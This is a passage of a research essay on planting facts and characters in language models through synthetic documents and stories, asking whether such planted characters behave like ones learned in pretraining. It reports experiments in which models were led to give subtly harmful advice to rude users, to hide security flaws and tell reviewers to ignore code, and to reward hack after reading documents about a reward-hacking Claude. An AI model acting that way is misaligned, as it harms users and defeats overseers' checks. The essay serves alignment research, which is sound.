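Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce agreement with the claims either. Slocum and colleagues planted six of them in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens, after which it began to repeat itself. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. With the cake claim, it sometimes noted that 350°F was common advice and then recommended 450°F anyway. Slocum and colleagues point out that models may not have been trained to question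 what they know, so a future model could do better.

Across three open model families with 1 to 72 billion weights, the claims were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones, and GPT-4.1 was among the models in which they were most firmly established.

For the third group of tests, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state and predicts whether a statement is true. On most topics, the probe classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false. A stricter version looked for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and truths. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, added 20 ordinary facts, and tested the probe on each topic after training it on the other 59. It detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's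 training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

### Where planted claims stay brittle

The absurd claims failed many of these tests. Haiku learned from Wang and colleagues' documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, and it used this law to solve physics problems. But when it was given descriptions of both the true and the false law and asked which was more likely, it chose the true one.

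The claim about code reviewers produced an even odder split. Wang and colleagues gave the model a system prompt that told it to hide security flaws in a user's code. After fine-tuning, it sometimes added comments telling reviewers to ignore the code, as one would if the claim were true. Yet it almost always rejected the claim when it compared the two versions. A planted claim can affect what a model does even when the model rejects it, so a single direct question is a poor test of whether the planting worked.

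Planting tends to work better for claims that were more plausible beforehand. Slocum and colleagues asked the original model to choose between the true and false versions of each claim and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability explained about 60% of the variation in most of the later scores. In terms of Bayes' rule, the documents act like evidence, and a claim that starts out very unlikely needs more of it.

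On this account, an invented chatbot should be among the easiest things to plant, since nothing in a model's earlier training contradicts the claim that some company makes a chatbot called Pangolin. Planting a claim about a famous character would be harder. But Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual claims, and they caution that values and larger systems of belief may behave differently. A character is more like a system of beliefs than an isolated fact such as a baking temperature.

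Labelling the documents as false had surprisingly little effect. A notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, weakened only the models' belief in the absurd claims. The models could recognise the notice if asked, but still absorbed the more plausible claims. They did not absorb a claim when the training conversations came with an instruction to pretend that it was true.

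### Claims that come up too often

Heavy training on one subject makes a model more likely than pretraining does to bring that subject up where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues planted in a model a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval in the United States. When they asked the model for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it invented a doctor whose sister had died of ALS and who was reviewing the results of the Relyvrio trial.

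Models could also sometimes name the planted subject when asked what false information they had recently learned. They named it about as often when asked what true information they had learned, so they were responding to the subject's unusual prominence rather than detecting a falsehood.

Mixing in ordinary web pages made the model less likely to bring up the subject unprompted. The researchers also reduced this by beginning every planted document with the same short tag and excluding the tag from the loss. The model still learned to write about the subject when the tag was present. Even with both measures, it mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

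This prominence probably contributed to GPT-4o's tendency to call itself Pangolin about half the time before it had seen any German replies. It also makes reverse recall harder to measure. A model that answers "Pangolin" when asked which chatbot replies in German may have learned the connection, or it may answer "Pangolin" to any question about chatbots. To tell which, researchers need a baseline like the random names in the celebrity experiment. A corpus about a single character can't provide one, so they would have to plant several other characters too.

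### Do the tests include reverse queries?

Some questions in the tests described above may reverse the order used in the documents by asking for the earlier item, but none of the tests scores those questions separately. The results therefore can't show whether 40,000 documents weaken the reversal curse.

This is harder to find out because most of the claims change one detail of something the model already knows. One planted claim is that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Roman concrete is already famous for repairing itself, so a model could name it as the ancient material that does so without having learned anything from the documents. A better test would use a name the model had never seen. Wang and colleagues' claim that astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024 comes close. A model trained only on text that puts the name first should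 have difficulty naming the dwarf planet discovered that year.

It might well succeed after training on varied documents, because some of them, such as a news report that opens with the discovery, are likely to put the name last. But the recipe leaves the order to chance, as ChatGPT's paraphrases of the Pangolin description did. The variety experiment changed the number of prompts but not the order of the facts, so it provides no evidence on this point either.

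The multiple-choice scores in these studies can't fill the gap, because they measure recognition and not recall.

### Stories whose characters share no name

*Story Imprinting* planted a trait in a type of character and gave the characters a new name, appearance and situation in each story, so the model had no single name to learn.

In the first experiment, they wrote stories in which one person asks another for advice about everyday matters, such as a trip or a household project. In most stories, both are polite and the advice is good. In the rest, the person asking for help suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three sets of 6,000 stories, with 0, 100 or 2,000 harmful ones. Another model then played a user who asked the fine-tuned assistant for help on topics the stories didn't cover,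 and either stayed polite or became rude.

With 100 harmful stories (1.7% of the total), the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. The model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations, and the original GPT-4.1 in 0.3%. The rate rose with 2,000 harmful stories.

Comparing these 100 stories with the thousands of documents that Slocum and colleagues needed is unfair to their method. The stories show the behaviour, whereas most of the documents describe a fact. The model trained on the stories also had to learn only one new response to a situation, without giving up something it already knew. Since each story was different, the result doesn't show how well the model would have learned from 100 copies of one.

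A second experiment went further from the training text. In 4,000 stories, a helper's body language suggested that he or she enjoyed or disliked working on spreadsheets. The helpers never said so, and their advice was always good. The researchers then made a fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 choose between pairs of tasks:

| Stories used in fine-tuning | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting media |
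|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral body language | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

No helper in the stories states such a choice, and the logic puzzles and comforting media don't appear in them. The model must have inferred something like a preference and applied it in a new format. This is strong evidence against a general inability to apply what it learned beyond the trained wording.

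### The affinity effect

The assistant is more likely to adopt a character's habits if the character resembles it. *Story Imprinting* calls this the *affinity effect*. The researchers measured it by giving two types of character different habits with the same trigger, such as the helpful people who talk about bees and the dismissive people who talk about crows.

The effect was largest for that pair and smaller when the two types were more alike. When both were polite but one gave help and the other asked for it, the assistant adopted the helper's habit in about 30% of conversations and the asker's in about 20%. In another test, the rival character was sarcastic, used lists and ended replies with a sentence in French. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt one by one, the assistant mostly showed more of that character's habit and less of the ordinary helper's.

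Even an incidental detail, such as where a character went to university, could affect whether the model adopted the character's habit. The researchers wrote stories about helpers with university mugs, sweatshirts or diplomas, and filled in the university's name only at the end, so the characters were otherwise identical on average. GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and that of helpers from less prestigious ones in 21.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model represents its assistant as similar to people from elite universities. The model might instead be deferring to prestigious sources, but Slocum and colleagues found that credibility hardly mattered, which counts against this explanation.

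None of this seems to require the model to recall a character's name. Documents about Pangolin train it to estimate

$$P(\text{German} \mid \text{Pangolin})$$

which is useful only if something in the prompt leads the model to Pangolin. The stories train it to estimate something more like

$$P(\text{habit} \mid \text{trigger, type of speaker})$$

An ordinary chat already meets both conditions, because the user provides the trigger and the assistant's own manner provides the type of speaker. The model also predicts in the same order as the stories, where the insult comes before the harmful advice. If this is right, story imprinting avoids the reversal curse because the model never has to recall an association in reverse.

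This argument is an inference from the design, since the main experiments measured habits, not recall. They also tested only whether the trigger produced the habit, not the reverse. To test the reverse, researchers could train the assistant to talk about bees in ordinary chats and check whether it became more like the helpful characters in other respects. The persona selection hypothesis depends on this step from behaviour to character, which the affinity effect doesn't establish.

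### Descriptions of Claude

The planted documents in Hu, Wright and colleagues' *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* describe an existing character, Claude. One set portrays Claude as prone to *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and the other portrays Claude as never doing this. Both sets discuss the behaviour without demonstrating it, so the experiment resembles the original Pangolin test on a much larger scale. The first set contains 149.9 million tokens and the second 92.3 million, and the models trained on them three times.

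The behaviour shifted slightly in the expected direction in most models. A pretrained Haiku model hacked its reward in 4.1% of responses before this training, 7.2% after the first set and 2.9% after the second. Most of the change came within about the first 59 million tokens, which suggests more text of the same kind would have added little.

Realistic post-training then weakened the effects considerably and removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviours, such as deceiving the user. Hu and colleagues describe this work as preliminary. In another experiment, models that had read documents about a reward-hacking Claude went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded hacking. They showed much more reward-seeking reasoning afterwards than models that had not read the documents. As with Pangolin's film reviews, a description with little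 visible effect made a matching behaviour easier to reinforce.

Anthropic now uses synthetic-document fine-tuning on Claude itself, with documents that fit its constitution for the model. It combines them with example conversations and reinforcement learning, and reports that all three reduce misaligned behaviour in tests that differ from the training. In a separate study on Anthropic's research blog, two models went through identical alignment fine-tuning but ended up with different values, depending on which written specification the researchers had used in an earlier stage of training. Planted text about a character is therefore now part of how a company shapes its assistant, as well as a laboratory substitute for pretraining.

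### A character planted during pretraining

Researchers can also add the character to the pretraining corpus. Tice and colleagues (2026), among others, have done this with text about well-behaved AI systems. Minder and colleagues argue that such text shapes a model's expectations but contains no examples of the desired assistant in action. Their method adds text in the assistant's voice to the corpus.

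The researchers began with a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant. A language model then read pretraining documents and wrote short first-person comments on them from the assistant's point of view, guided by those principles. The researchers inserted 51.4 million of these comments, averaging 53 tokens each, into about a tenth of the documents. The comments made up about 2.7 billion of the corpus's 500 billion tokens. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on this corpus and a smaller one, with 1.7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. They then post-trained both models on 300,000 conversations in the same voice.

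One version of the model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in the last phase. The first followed the constitution better, especially on hard questions. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the late version ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models that had never seen the comments. Both versions were trained on exactly the same tokens, so neither the amount of text nor its variety can explain these differences.

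The advantage also grew with scale. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the early version chose the safe option about 4 percentage points more often than the late one in the smaller model, and about 19 points more often in the larger. The larger model had both more weights and more pretraining, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

However, adding the comments only at the end protected the model against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers, at least as well as adding them from the start. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent training strengthens refusals. The benefits shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the voice of the comments, so even a character with 2.7 billion tokens of text needed something to connect it to the assistant.

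That connection runs in one direction. A special marker comes before every comment and before every reply in post-training, and the researchers excluded the marker from the loss. The model therefore learned to go from the marker to the assistant's values, but wasn't trained to go from the values to the marker. Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that it couldn't. It never had to, because every conversation supplies the marker, and this is one reason the method's success doesn't show whether reverse recall works.

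### How the corpora compare

The studies differ greatly in how much planted text they used. The token counts for *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* and for Wang and colleagues are based on an assumed 500 tokens per document, and those for Pangolin and the 6,000 stories are rough estimates from their length. The other counts come from the studies.

| Study | Planted text | Tokens | Stage |
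|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pangolin experiments | 300 short descriptions per chatbot | Thousands | Fine-tuning |
| *Story Imprinting*, harmful advice | 6,000 stories, 100 or 2,000 with the trait | 4–8 million | Fine-tuning |
| *Story Imprinting*, rival characters | 8,000 stories | 5.5 million | Fine-tuning |
| *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | 10,000 documents per fact | 5 million | Fine-tuning |
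| Wang and colleagues | 40,000 documents per claim | 20 million | Fine-tuning |
| Slocum and colleagues | 40,000 documents per claim | 20 million | Fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | Two sets of documents about Claude | 92.3 and 149.9 million, three passes each | Further training of pretrained models |
| Minder and colleagues | 51.4 million first-person comments | 2.7 billion | Pretraining |

A larger corpus doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. One hundred stories showing a habit produced it in 16% of the triggering conversations, while 149.9 million tokens describing one made it only about three percentage points more common in Haiku. The behaviours and tests are too different for a precise comparison, but stories that show how a character acts may be far more efficient than descriptions.

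A total also doesn't show what share of the training text is about the subject. Planted documents made up half of Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning data, while the assistant's comments made up about half a percent of Minder and colleagues' corpus. Text about a character from the web is usually a much smaller share still. Concentrated training makes the subject unnaturally prominent, and adding more documents about it makes it even more so.

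For the reversal curse, as with the Pangolin paraphrases, the total number of documents matters less than the share that puts the trait before the name. If 5% of a 40,000-document corpus did so, that would be 2,000 documents, the lower end of the range in which Slocum and colleagues' models began to adopt false claims. At 1%, it would be only 400. A new name with nothing to contradict it might need far fewer, so a large corpus could happen to include enough reversed statements for a model to name its character from a trait.

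## What do these limits imply for using planted characters as stand-ins?

Planted characters are fairly good stand-ins when a study names the character and tests what a model can do with its description. They are poor stand-ins when a study tests for the step from behaviour to character and doesn't find it, because the planted text may never have trained that step. Better planted text would help in both cases, but how much depends on whether pretraining gives a model anything that a well-written set of documents can't.

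### If only the text matters

On one view, a planted character becomes a fair stand-in once its corpus matches pretraining data in order, wording and frequency. The main argument is that pretraining and fine-tuning train the same kind of network on the same objective, and that the reversal curse and paraphrase dependence also appear in models that learned their facts without fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models, trained from scratch on invented biographies, showed both limits.

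Sherlock Holmes and Pangolin would then differ because people have written about Holmes in many orders and from many angles, whereas ChatGPT wrote nearly everything about Pangolin from a handful of sentences. Berglund and colleagues introduced paraphrases to make their data more like real pretraining data, which they reasoned states the same fact many times in different phrasings. The paraphrases did help GPT-3 act on the descriptions, as this view would predict.

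The view is also convenient, because researchers can in principle measure and fix every mismatch. Frequency is the hardest to fix. Suppose a web corpus mentions some minor character in one document per million. To give Pangolin's 300 documents the same share, researchers would have to mix them with 300 million others, which would amount to pretraining. They could match the number of documents instead, but Pangolin would then make up a far larger share of the training data than any minor character does of the web.

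### If pretraining also builds the means of using facts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, give the best reason to think that matching the text isn't enough. They studied how a model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" comes to predict that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Fine-tuning must have stored the new fact in a form that the rest of the network can find and use, although nothing in the fine-tuning data required this. Their explanation is that pretraining has already built *extractive structures*, groups of components that work together to use stored facts:

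- *Informative components* hold the new fact (John Doe lives in Tokyo) as changes to their weights.
- *Upstream components* process the prompt so that "John Doe" reaches the stored fact.
- *Downstream components* turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

Only the changes to the informative components matter for the new fact. The model already had the rest.

Feng and colleagues tested two kinds of inference in OLMo-7B, an open model whose network has 32 layers that process text one after another. In one, the model starts from the new fact and adds something it already knew, as with John Doe's language. In the other, it learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and has to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple, so it starts from existing knowledge and arrives at the new fact. The researchers ranked the correct answer among all the answers in the test set, with 0 as the best rank. Freezing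 some of the layers during fine-tuning gave these average ranks:

| Layers frozen | New fact, then existing knowledge | Existing knowledge, then new fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.5 |

The models recalled the new facts themselves perfectly, except when all the layers were frozen. Two models can therefore pass the same recall test but differ greatly in what else they can do with a fact, depending on where training stored it. Researchers often plant characters by training only a small set of added weights, and this result is a reason to check whether that method changes what the model can infer.

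The mayor example also bears on the step from traits to character. The training sentence puts the name last, and the model could reach that name from a clue about a temple that the sentence doesn't mention. A planted name can evidently be within reach of a description that the model has to work out for itself, provided that the text has the right order. (Ranking a name among candidates is easier than producing it unaided, though.)

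Feng and colleagues propose that extractive structures form when a model that already knows a fact trains on text that states one of the fact's consequences. The model could memorise the consequence, but it could also learn to derive it from the stored fact, and that skill would then work for later facts too. If this is right, the order of the training documents should matter, because a model that always reads the consequence before the fact has nothing to derive it from.

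To test this, they invented consequences that no pretraining corpus contains. They assigned random animals to cities and made up two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained the model on these facts and consequences in three orders: all the facts first, all the consequences first, or everything shuffled. They then fine-tuned each version on facts about new people and tested it on the consequences for those people. All three versions had learned the original facts and consequences, but the one trained on the consequences first did much worse on the new people. The researchers found the same effect in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Training on the same sentences therefore doesn't guarantee the same abilities.

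Another experiment tried to isolate the skill in the model's weights. The researchers took the change in weights from the second half of facts-first training, when the model was learning the consequences, and added it to a copy that had learned different facts about the same 80 names:

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{\text{other facts}} + (W_{\text{facts, then consequences}} - W_{\text{facts}})$$

The copy could then derive the consequences of its own facts. The average rank of the right answer improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the change from training on the consequences alone improved the rank only to 8.38.

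This evidence is limited because the researchers used further training of a pretrained model as a stand-in for pretraining, and tested only two-step inferences. Models often made these inferences only at certain learning rates, so the researchers concentrated on the rates that worked most reliably. The consequences-first version also kept a little of the ability, and the researchers don't know why.

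### What this would mean for characters

A corpus that mentions Holmes contains both descriptions of him and scenes in which he acts as described. A model can therefore learn from the scenes how to use the descriptions. Researchers who plant a character often leave such scenes out to test whether descriptions alone are enough. The model then has to rely on structures it formed from other text.

That should work for familiar behaviour but might not for unfamiliar behaviour. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-3 already knew tasks like answering in German from pretraining, so the lack of examples mattered less, and they suggest unfamiliar tasks as a harder test. In their experiments, adding demonstrations of other chatbots improved the results. This fits Feng and colleagues' account, since the extra data showed the model how descriptions lead to behaviour, but the experiment didn't test that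 account.

On this view, planted characters aren't necessarily weaker than those learned in pretraining. The model learns about planted characters when the structures are already in place, whereas a character it first read about early in pretraining might become fully usable only through later mentions.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) identifies another property that matching the text might not reproduce. It distinguishes *active* facts, which a model can build on when it learns something new, from *inert* facts, which it can recall but not build on in a given task. Mehri and Schütze took 70 relations that language models had learned in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with random words, so that the answer for every place in Europe became "crab". They fine-tuned models on Paris and other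 examples, then tested whether the models also answered "crab" for Munich.

Generalization depended heavily on how accurately a simple linear classifier could read the original answer, Europe, from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. Across relations, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and generalization was 0.87 to 0.92 within each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Generalization correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74, with how accurately the model recalled the original answers. After Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers and examples, and how often the subjects appear in a pretraining corpus, the classifier's accuracy still correlated with generalization at 0.70 to 0.82.

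In persona selection, new training also builds on existing knowledge. Even if a planted character and a pretraining character matched on every recall test, training on one trait could bring out the other traits of only one of them. However, the study is correlational, and all 70 original relations came from pretraining, so it doesn't show that new training builds less on planted facts than on pretrained ones.

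Someone who thinks only the text matters can accept much of this by counting the order of the documents as part of what has to match. Extractive structures come from training on text, so a model pretrained from scratch on the right text in the right order would presumably acquire them. The disagreement is over whether researchers can achieve the same match by adding documents to a finished model. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that they can't always, as does Minder and colleagues' finding that the same passages had different effects early and late in pretraining. Neither result shows how large the error is for a typical planted character. Extractive structures also don't offer a way around the reversal curse, which Feng and colleagues cite as a case where this kind of generalization is absent.

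### How researchers describe their own datasets

Researchers who plant characters have been fairly open about how their data differs from pretraining data. Berglund and colleagues describe theirs as "small, artificial datasets" and write that the differences may be important. They add that their results may underestimate what models can do because the fine-tuning set is "small and non-diverse". They also allow that models may generalise differently about the facts in the celebrity study because GPT-4 invented those facts.

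Imran and colleagues note that they tested only facts from "recent LLM training data", and call for more realistic set-ups than fictitious chatbots. They trained on the descriptions before the matching behaviour, a precaution suggested by Feng and colleagues' work. *Story Imprinting* reports weak transfer in pretraining-like data, and also that simple triggered habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat dialogues.

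A small, uniform dataset can make a model look less capable than it would be if trained on richer text, but testing it right after training can make the effect look stronger than it would be in ordinary use.

### Errors in both directions

Researchers can miss an effect completely if a planted character's documents always put the name first. If none of Pangolin's documents mentions German before the name, a model may be unable to name Pangolin from its German replies, even though it can name Holmes from his habits. Researchers can also miss a model's ability to act on a description if the documents use only one wording. In both cases, they would underestimate what a model can do with a character from pretraining.

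Slocum and colleagues found that dense text has the opposite effect, making the planted subject come up where it doesn't belong. Text can also be dense because a cue appears many times within one document. In the university stories in *Story Imprinting*, objects such as mugs and sweatshirts pointed to the helper's university five to eight times per story, which the researchers call very unnatural.

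Uniform text can teach a model habits unrelated to the character, such as the short replies of Imran and colleagues' models. Researchers also usually test a model right after planting a character, before further training can make it forget. By contrast, after its last sentence about a minor character from a novel, a model may train on billions more tokens before anyone asks about them.

Further training can also make a model show a character's habit when the prompt doesn't name that character. After reinforcement learning rewarded Pangolin's German film reviews, Berglund and colleagues' model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots. The description of Pangolin had been crucial for discovering the reward, but the model no longer depended on it. Anyone who tested the model only after this training would have overestimated how closely it associated German with Pangolin.

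There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because they affect different tests. Tests on the same fine-tuned model might overestimate how readily a pretraining character shows its habits when a prompt names it, and underestimate how readily those habits elicit the character.

### Which conclusions carry over?

Existence proofs carry over best from planted characters to characters learned in pretraining. If a model trained only on descriptions of Pangolin answers in German, then at least one language model can turn a description into behaviour, and that claim depends little on when the model read the description. Feng and colleagues' account strengthens the inference, because a few hundred sentences probably couldn't have built the structures the model used, so those structures must have come from pretraining. But an existence proof doesn't show how often the effect occurs, or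 whether the web contains the kind of text that produces it.

Recall prompted by a character's name also carries over reasonably well, because most planted text puts the name first, as articles about real and fictional figures usually do. The comparison is weakest for rare characters, since even leading models often fail to recall rare facts that they can complete in their original context.

Effect sizes carry over badly, and can mislead even about the experiment they come from. In another part of *Story Imprinting*, researchers wrote stories in which characters argued for putting either future generations or people alive today first. They varied which side had the characters from elite universities, then asked GPT-4.1 to choose between fictional charities:

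| Stories used in fine-tuning | Average probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|
| None | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 69.2% |
| Elite characters put the future first | 71.8% |
| Elite characters put the present first | 44.8% |

Compared with the original GPT-4.1, both sets of elite characters seem to have made the model more future-focused, even the set that argued for focusing on the present. Training on stories about this debate with randomly assigned universities raised the probability of a future-focused answer by 53 points. Compared with that model, the future-focused elite characters made almost no difference, and the present-focused ones lowered the probability by 24 points. A difference between two characters planted under the same conditions is therefore more likely to carry over than a difference between a planted character and an untouched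 model.

Null results from planted characters are the least safe to generalise from, because they can have so many causes. The training text may have given the name and description in the wrong order or used too few wordings, the learning rate may have been one at which models don't draw inferences from new facts, or the prompt may be in the wrong format. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) analyses the format problem mathematically in a very small network. There, fine-tuning can make facts from pretraining available in a new format, even facts absent from the fine-tuning data, if it covers enough of the relations and sentence templates in which pretraining expressed them. Otherwise, facts can remain in the weights but be inaccessible in that format. Facts repeated more often in pretraining are easier to extract. A model that fails to act as a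 planted character in a chat may therefore still have learned the character's description.

Selecting a character from its behaviour is a reverse query, so a failure is hard to interpret. It may only mean that the planted text put the name before the trait. A success is informative, as long as the researchers know whether the planted text ever put the trait first.

Good recall from the name doesn't remove that doubt. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, a study that moved selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the pretrained original, found two pathways for retrieving a fine-tuned relation. The model can add information about the relation while processing the name, or recall that information at the last position before the answer. Sometimes either pathway is enough, and sometimes the model needs both. A prompt that contains only German replies has no name to process, so success with a prompt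 that names Pangolin may depend on a pathway that isn't available without the name.

### When a failed test is no evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether the model can get from the trait to the character. The chatbot from the earlier example answers in German and hides its mistakes, and separate documents describe the two habits. Researchers train the model on ordinary German conversations, then check whether it starts to hide mistakes. Suppose a model would pass this test by chance 10% of the time.

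Let *r* be the probability that the route from German to the chatbot works. To keep things simple, assume that a model that selects personas always passes when the route works, and otherwise passes only by chance. Then

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{selection}) = (1 - r) \times 0.9$$

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{no selection}) = 0.9$$

The ratio of the second probability to the first, 1/(1 − *r*), is the strength of a failure as evidence against persona selection. The last column below starts from a 50% probability that the selection hypothesis is true:

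| How often the route works | Failure if selection is true | Failure if it is false | Ratio against selection | Probability of selection after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Half the time | 45% | 90% | 2 | 33% |
| 80% of the time | 18% | 90% | 5 | 17% |

If the model has no way to get from the trait to the character, failure is 90% likely whether or not persona selection is true, so a failure isn't evidence either way. Repeating the test doesn't help, because each new failure is just as uninformative. If the model can get from the trait to the character 80% of the time, the same failure lowers the odds of persona selection by a factor of 5.

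Researchers often don't know which case applies. If they think it equally likely that the route never works and that it works 80% of the time, the average probability of failure under selection is 54%, and the ratio drops to about 1.7. Checking whether the route exists would then be more useful than repeating the selection test.

The calculation leaves out that the model might link the two traits directly, without going through the name. If some documents had said that the chatbot answers in German and hides its mistakes, the model might have learned to expect hidden mistakes in any German conversation. Suppose this direct link works half the time and the route through the name never does. Failure is then only 45% likely under selection, which would make it evidence again unless the direct link works equally well in a model that doesn't select personas. In that case, failure is 45% likely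 in both models, and the ratio is back to 1.

A direct link between traits wouldn't show that the model had identified a particular character, so researchers have to decide in advance whether to count it as persona selection.

### Checks for future studies

The most useful check is also one of the cheapest. Before testing selection, researchers can ask the model which character has the trait, first without options and then with a list of names:

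| Names the character unaided | Picks it from a list | What a failed selection test would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Evidence against selection |
| Yes | No | Probably still evidence against selection, since the model can recall the name |
| No | Yes | Weak evidence, since the model may only be checking each name against the trait |
| No | No | Almost no evidence |

Lin and colleagues found the second row's pattern in models trained on text that gave the description before the name.

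Researchers should also compare the probability of the correct name with that of a random planted name, as Berglund and colleagues did, which requires planting several characters. They should repeat the check after any further training, since the model may forget the name. Even a good result is only indirect evidence, because a model that can answer an explicit question doesn't necessarily use the same association when it is trained on behaviour.

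All these tests should use wordings and formats that the planted text doesn't contain. Each test should also use more than one prompt, because GPT-3's scores on the chatbot tasks depended so much on the prompt format.

To find out whether the text caused a failure, researchers could plant three otherwise similar characters: one whose name always comes before the trait, one whose name always comes after it, and one with both orders. They should keep the amount of text the same and swap the traits between characters in repeat runs, as *Story Imprinting* did with bees and crows. That study also inserted university names into finished stories, and the same method would keep the text about different characters almost identical. If a model selects only the characters whose traits came first, the reversal curse caused the failure with name-first text.

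The number of planted documents and their share of the training text need separate tests. *Story Imprinting* varied the number of harmful stories within a fixed total, which changes both at once. Keeping the same harmful stories and adding more ordinary text would show how quickly the effect weakens as the mixture becomes more like a web corpus. Training on unrelated text afterwards and testing again would show how much of the effect depends on the planted text being recent.

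None of this shows how a pretraining character behaves, so researchers will eventually have to test real ones. Rare characters make the fairest comparison, and researchers can measure how rare they are when a model's corpus is public. Mehri and Schütze used a search engine called infini-gram to get exact counts of their subjects' names in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. Researchers could use a similar tool to find minor characters, read the passages that mention them, and count how often a trait comes before the name. They could then plant an invented character using the same number of passages, with the trait before the name in the same proportion of them.

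It would be wise to test the real characters before and after the planting. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that fine-tuning on little-known facts left models less factually accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones. It proves that such training can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one. Planting an unknown chatbot might damage recall of rare characters in the same way, making them look more like the planted one than they did before.

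Pretraining small models from scratch would most directly test whether the training stage matters. Researchers could plant the same documents throughout pretraining, at the end of it, or by fine-tuning the finished model. They could also vary whether the model reads descriptions of a character before or after scenes where the character acts on them, as Feng and colleagues' work suggests. If the character behaves the same in every version, there is less reason to worry about anything other than the content of the documents.

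Minder and colleagues' results suggest, though, that planting a character early helps more in larger models. If the planting stage makes no difference in a small model, that could therefore be another null result that doesn't hold in larger ones.
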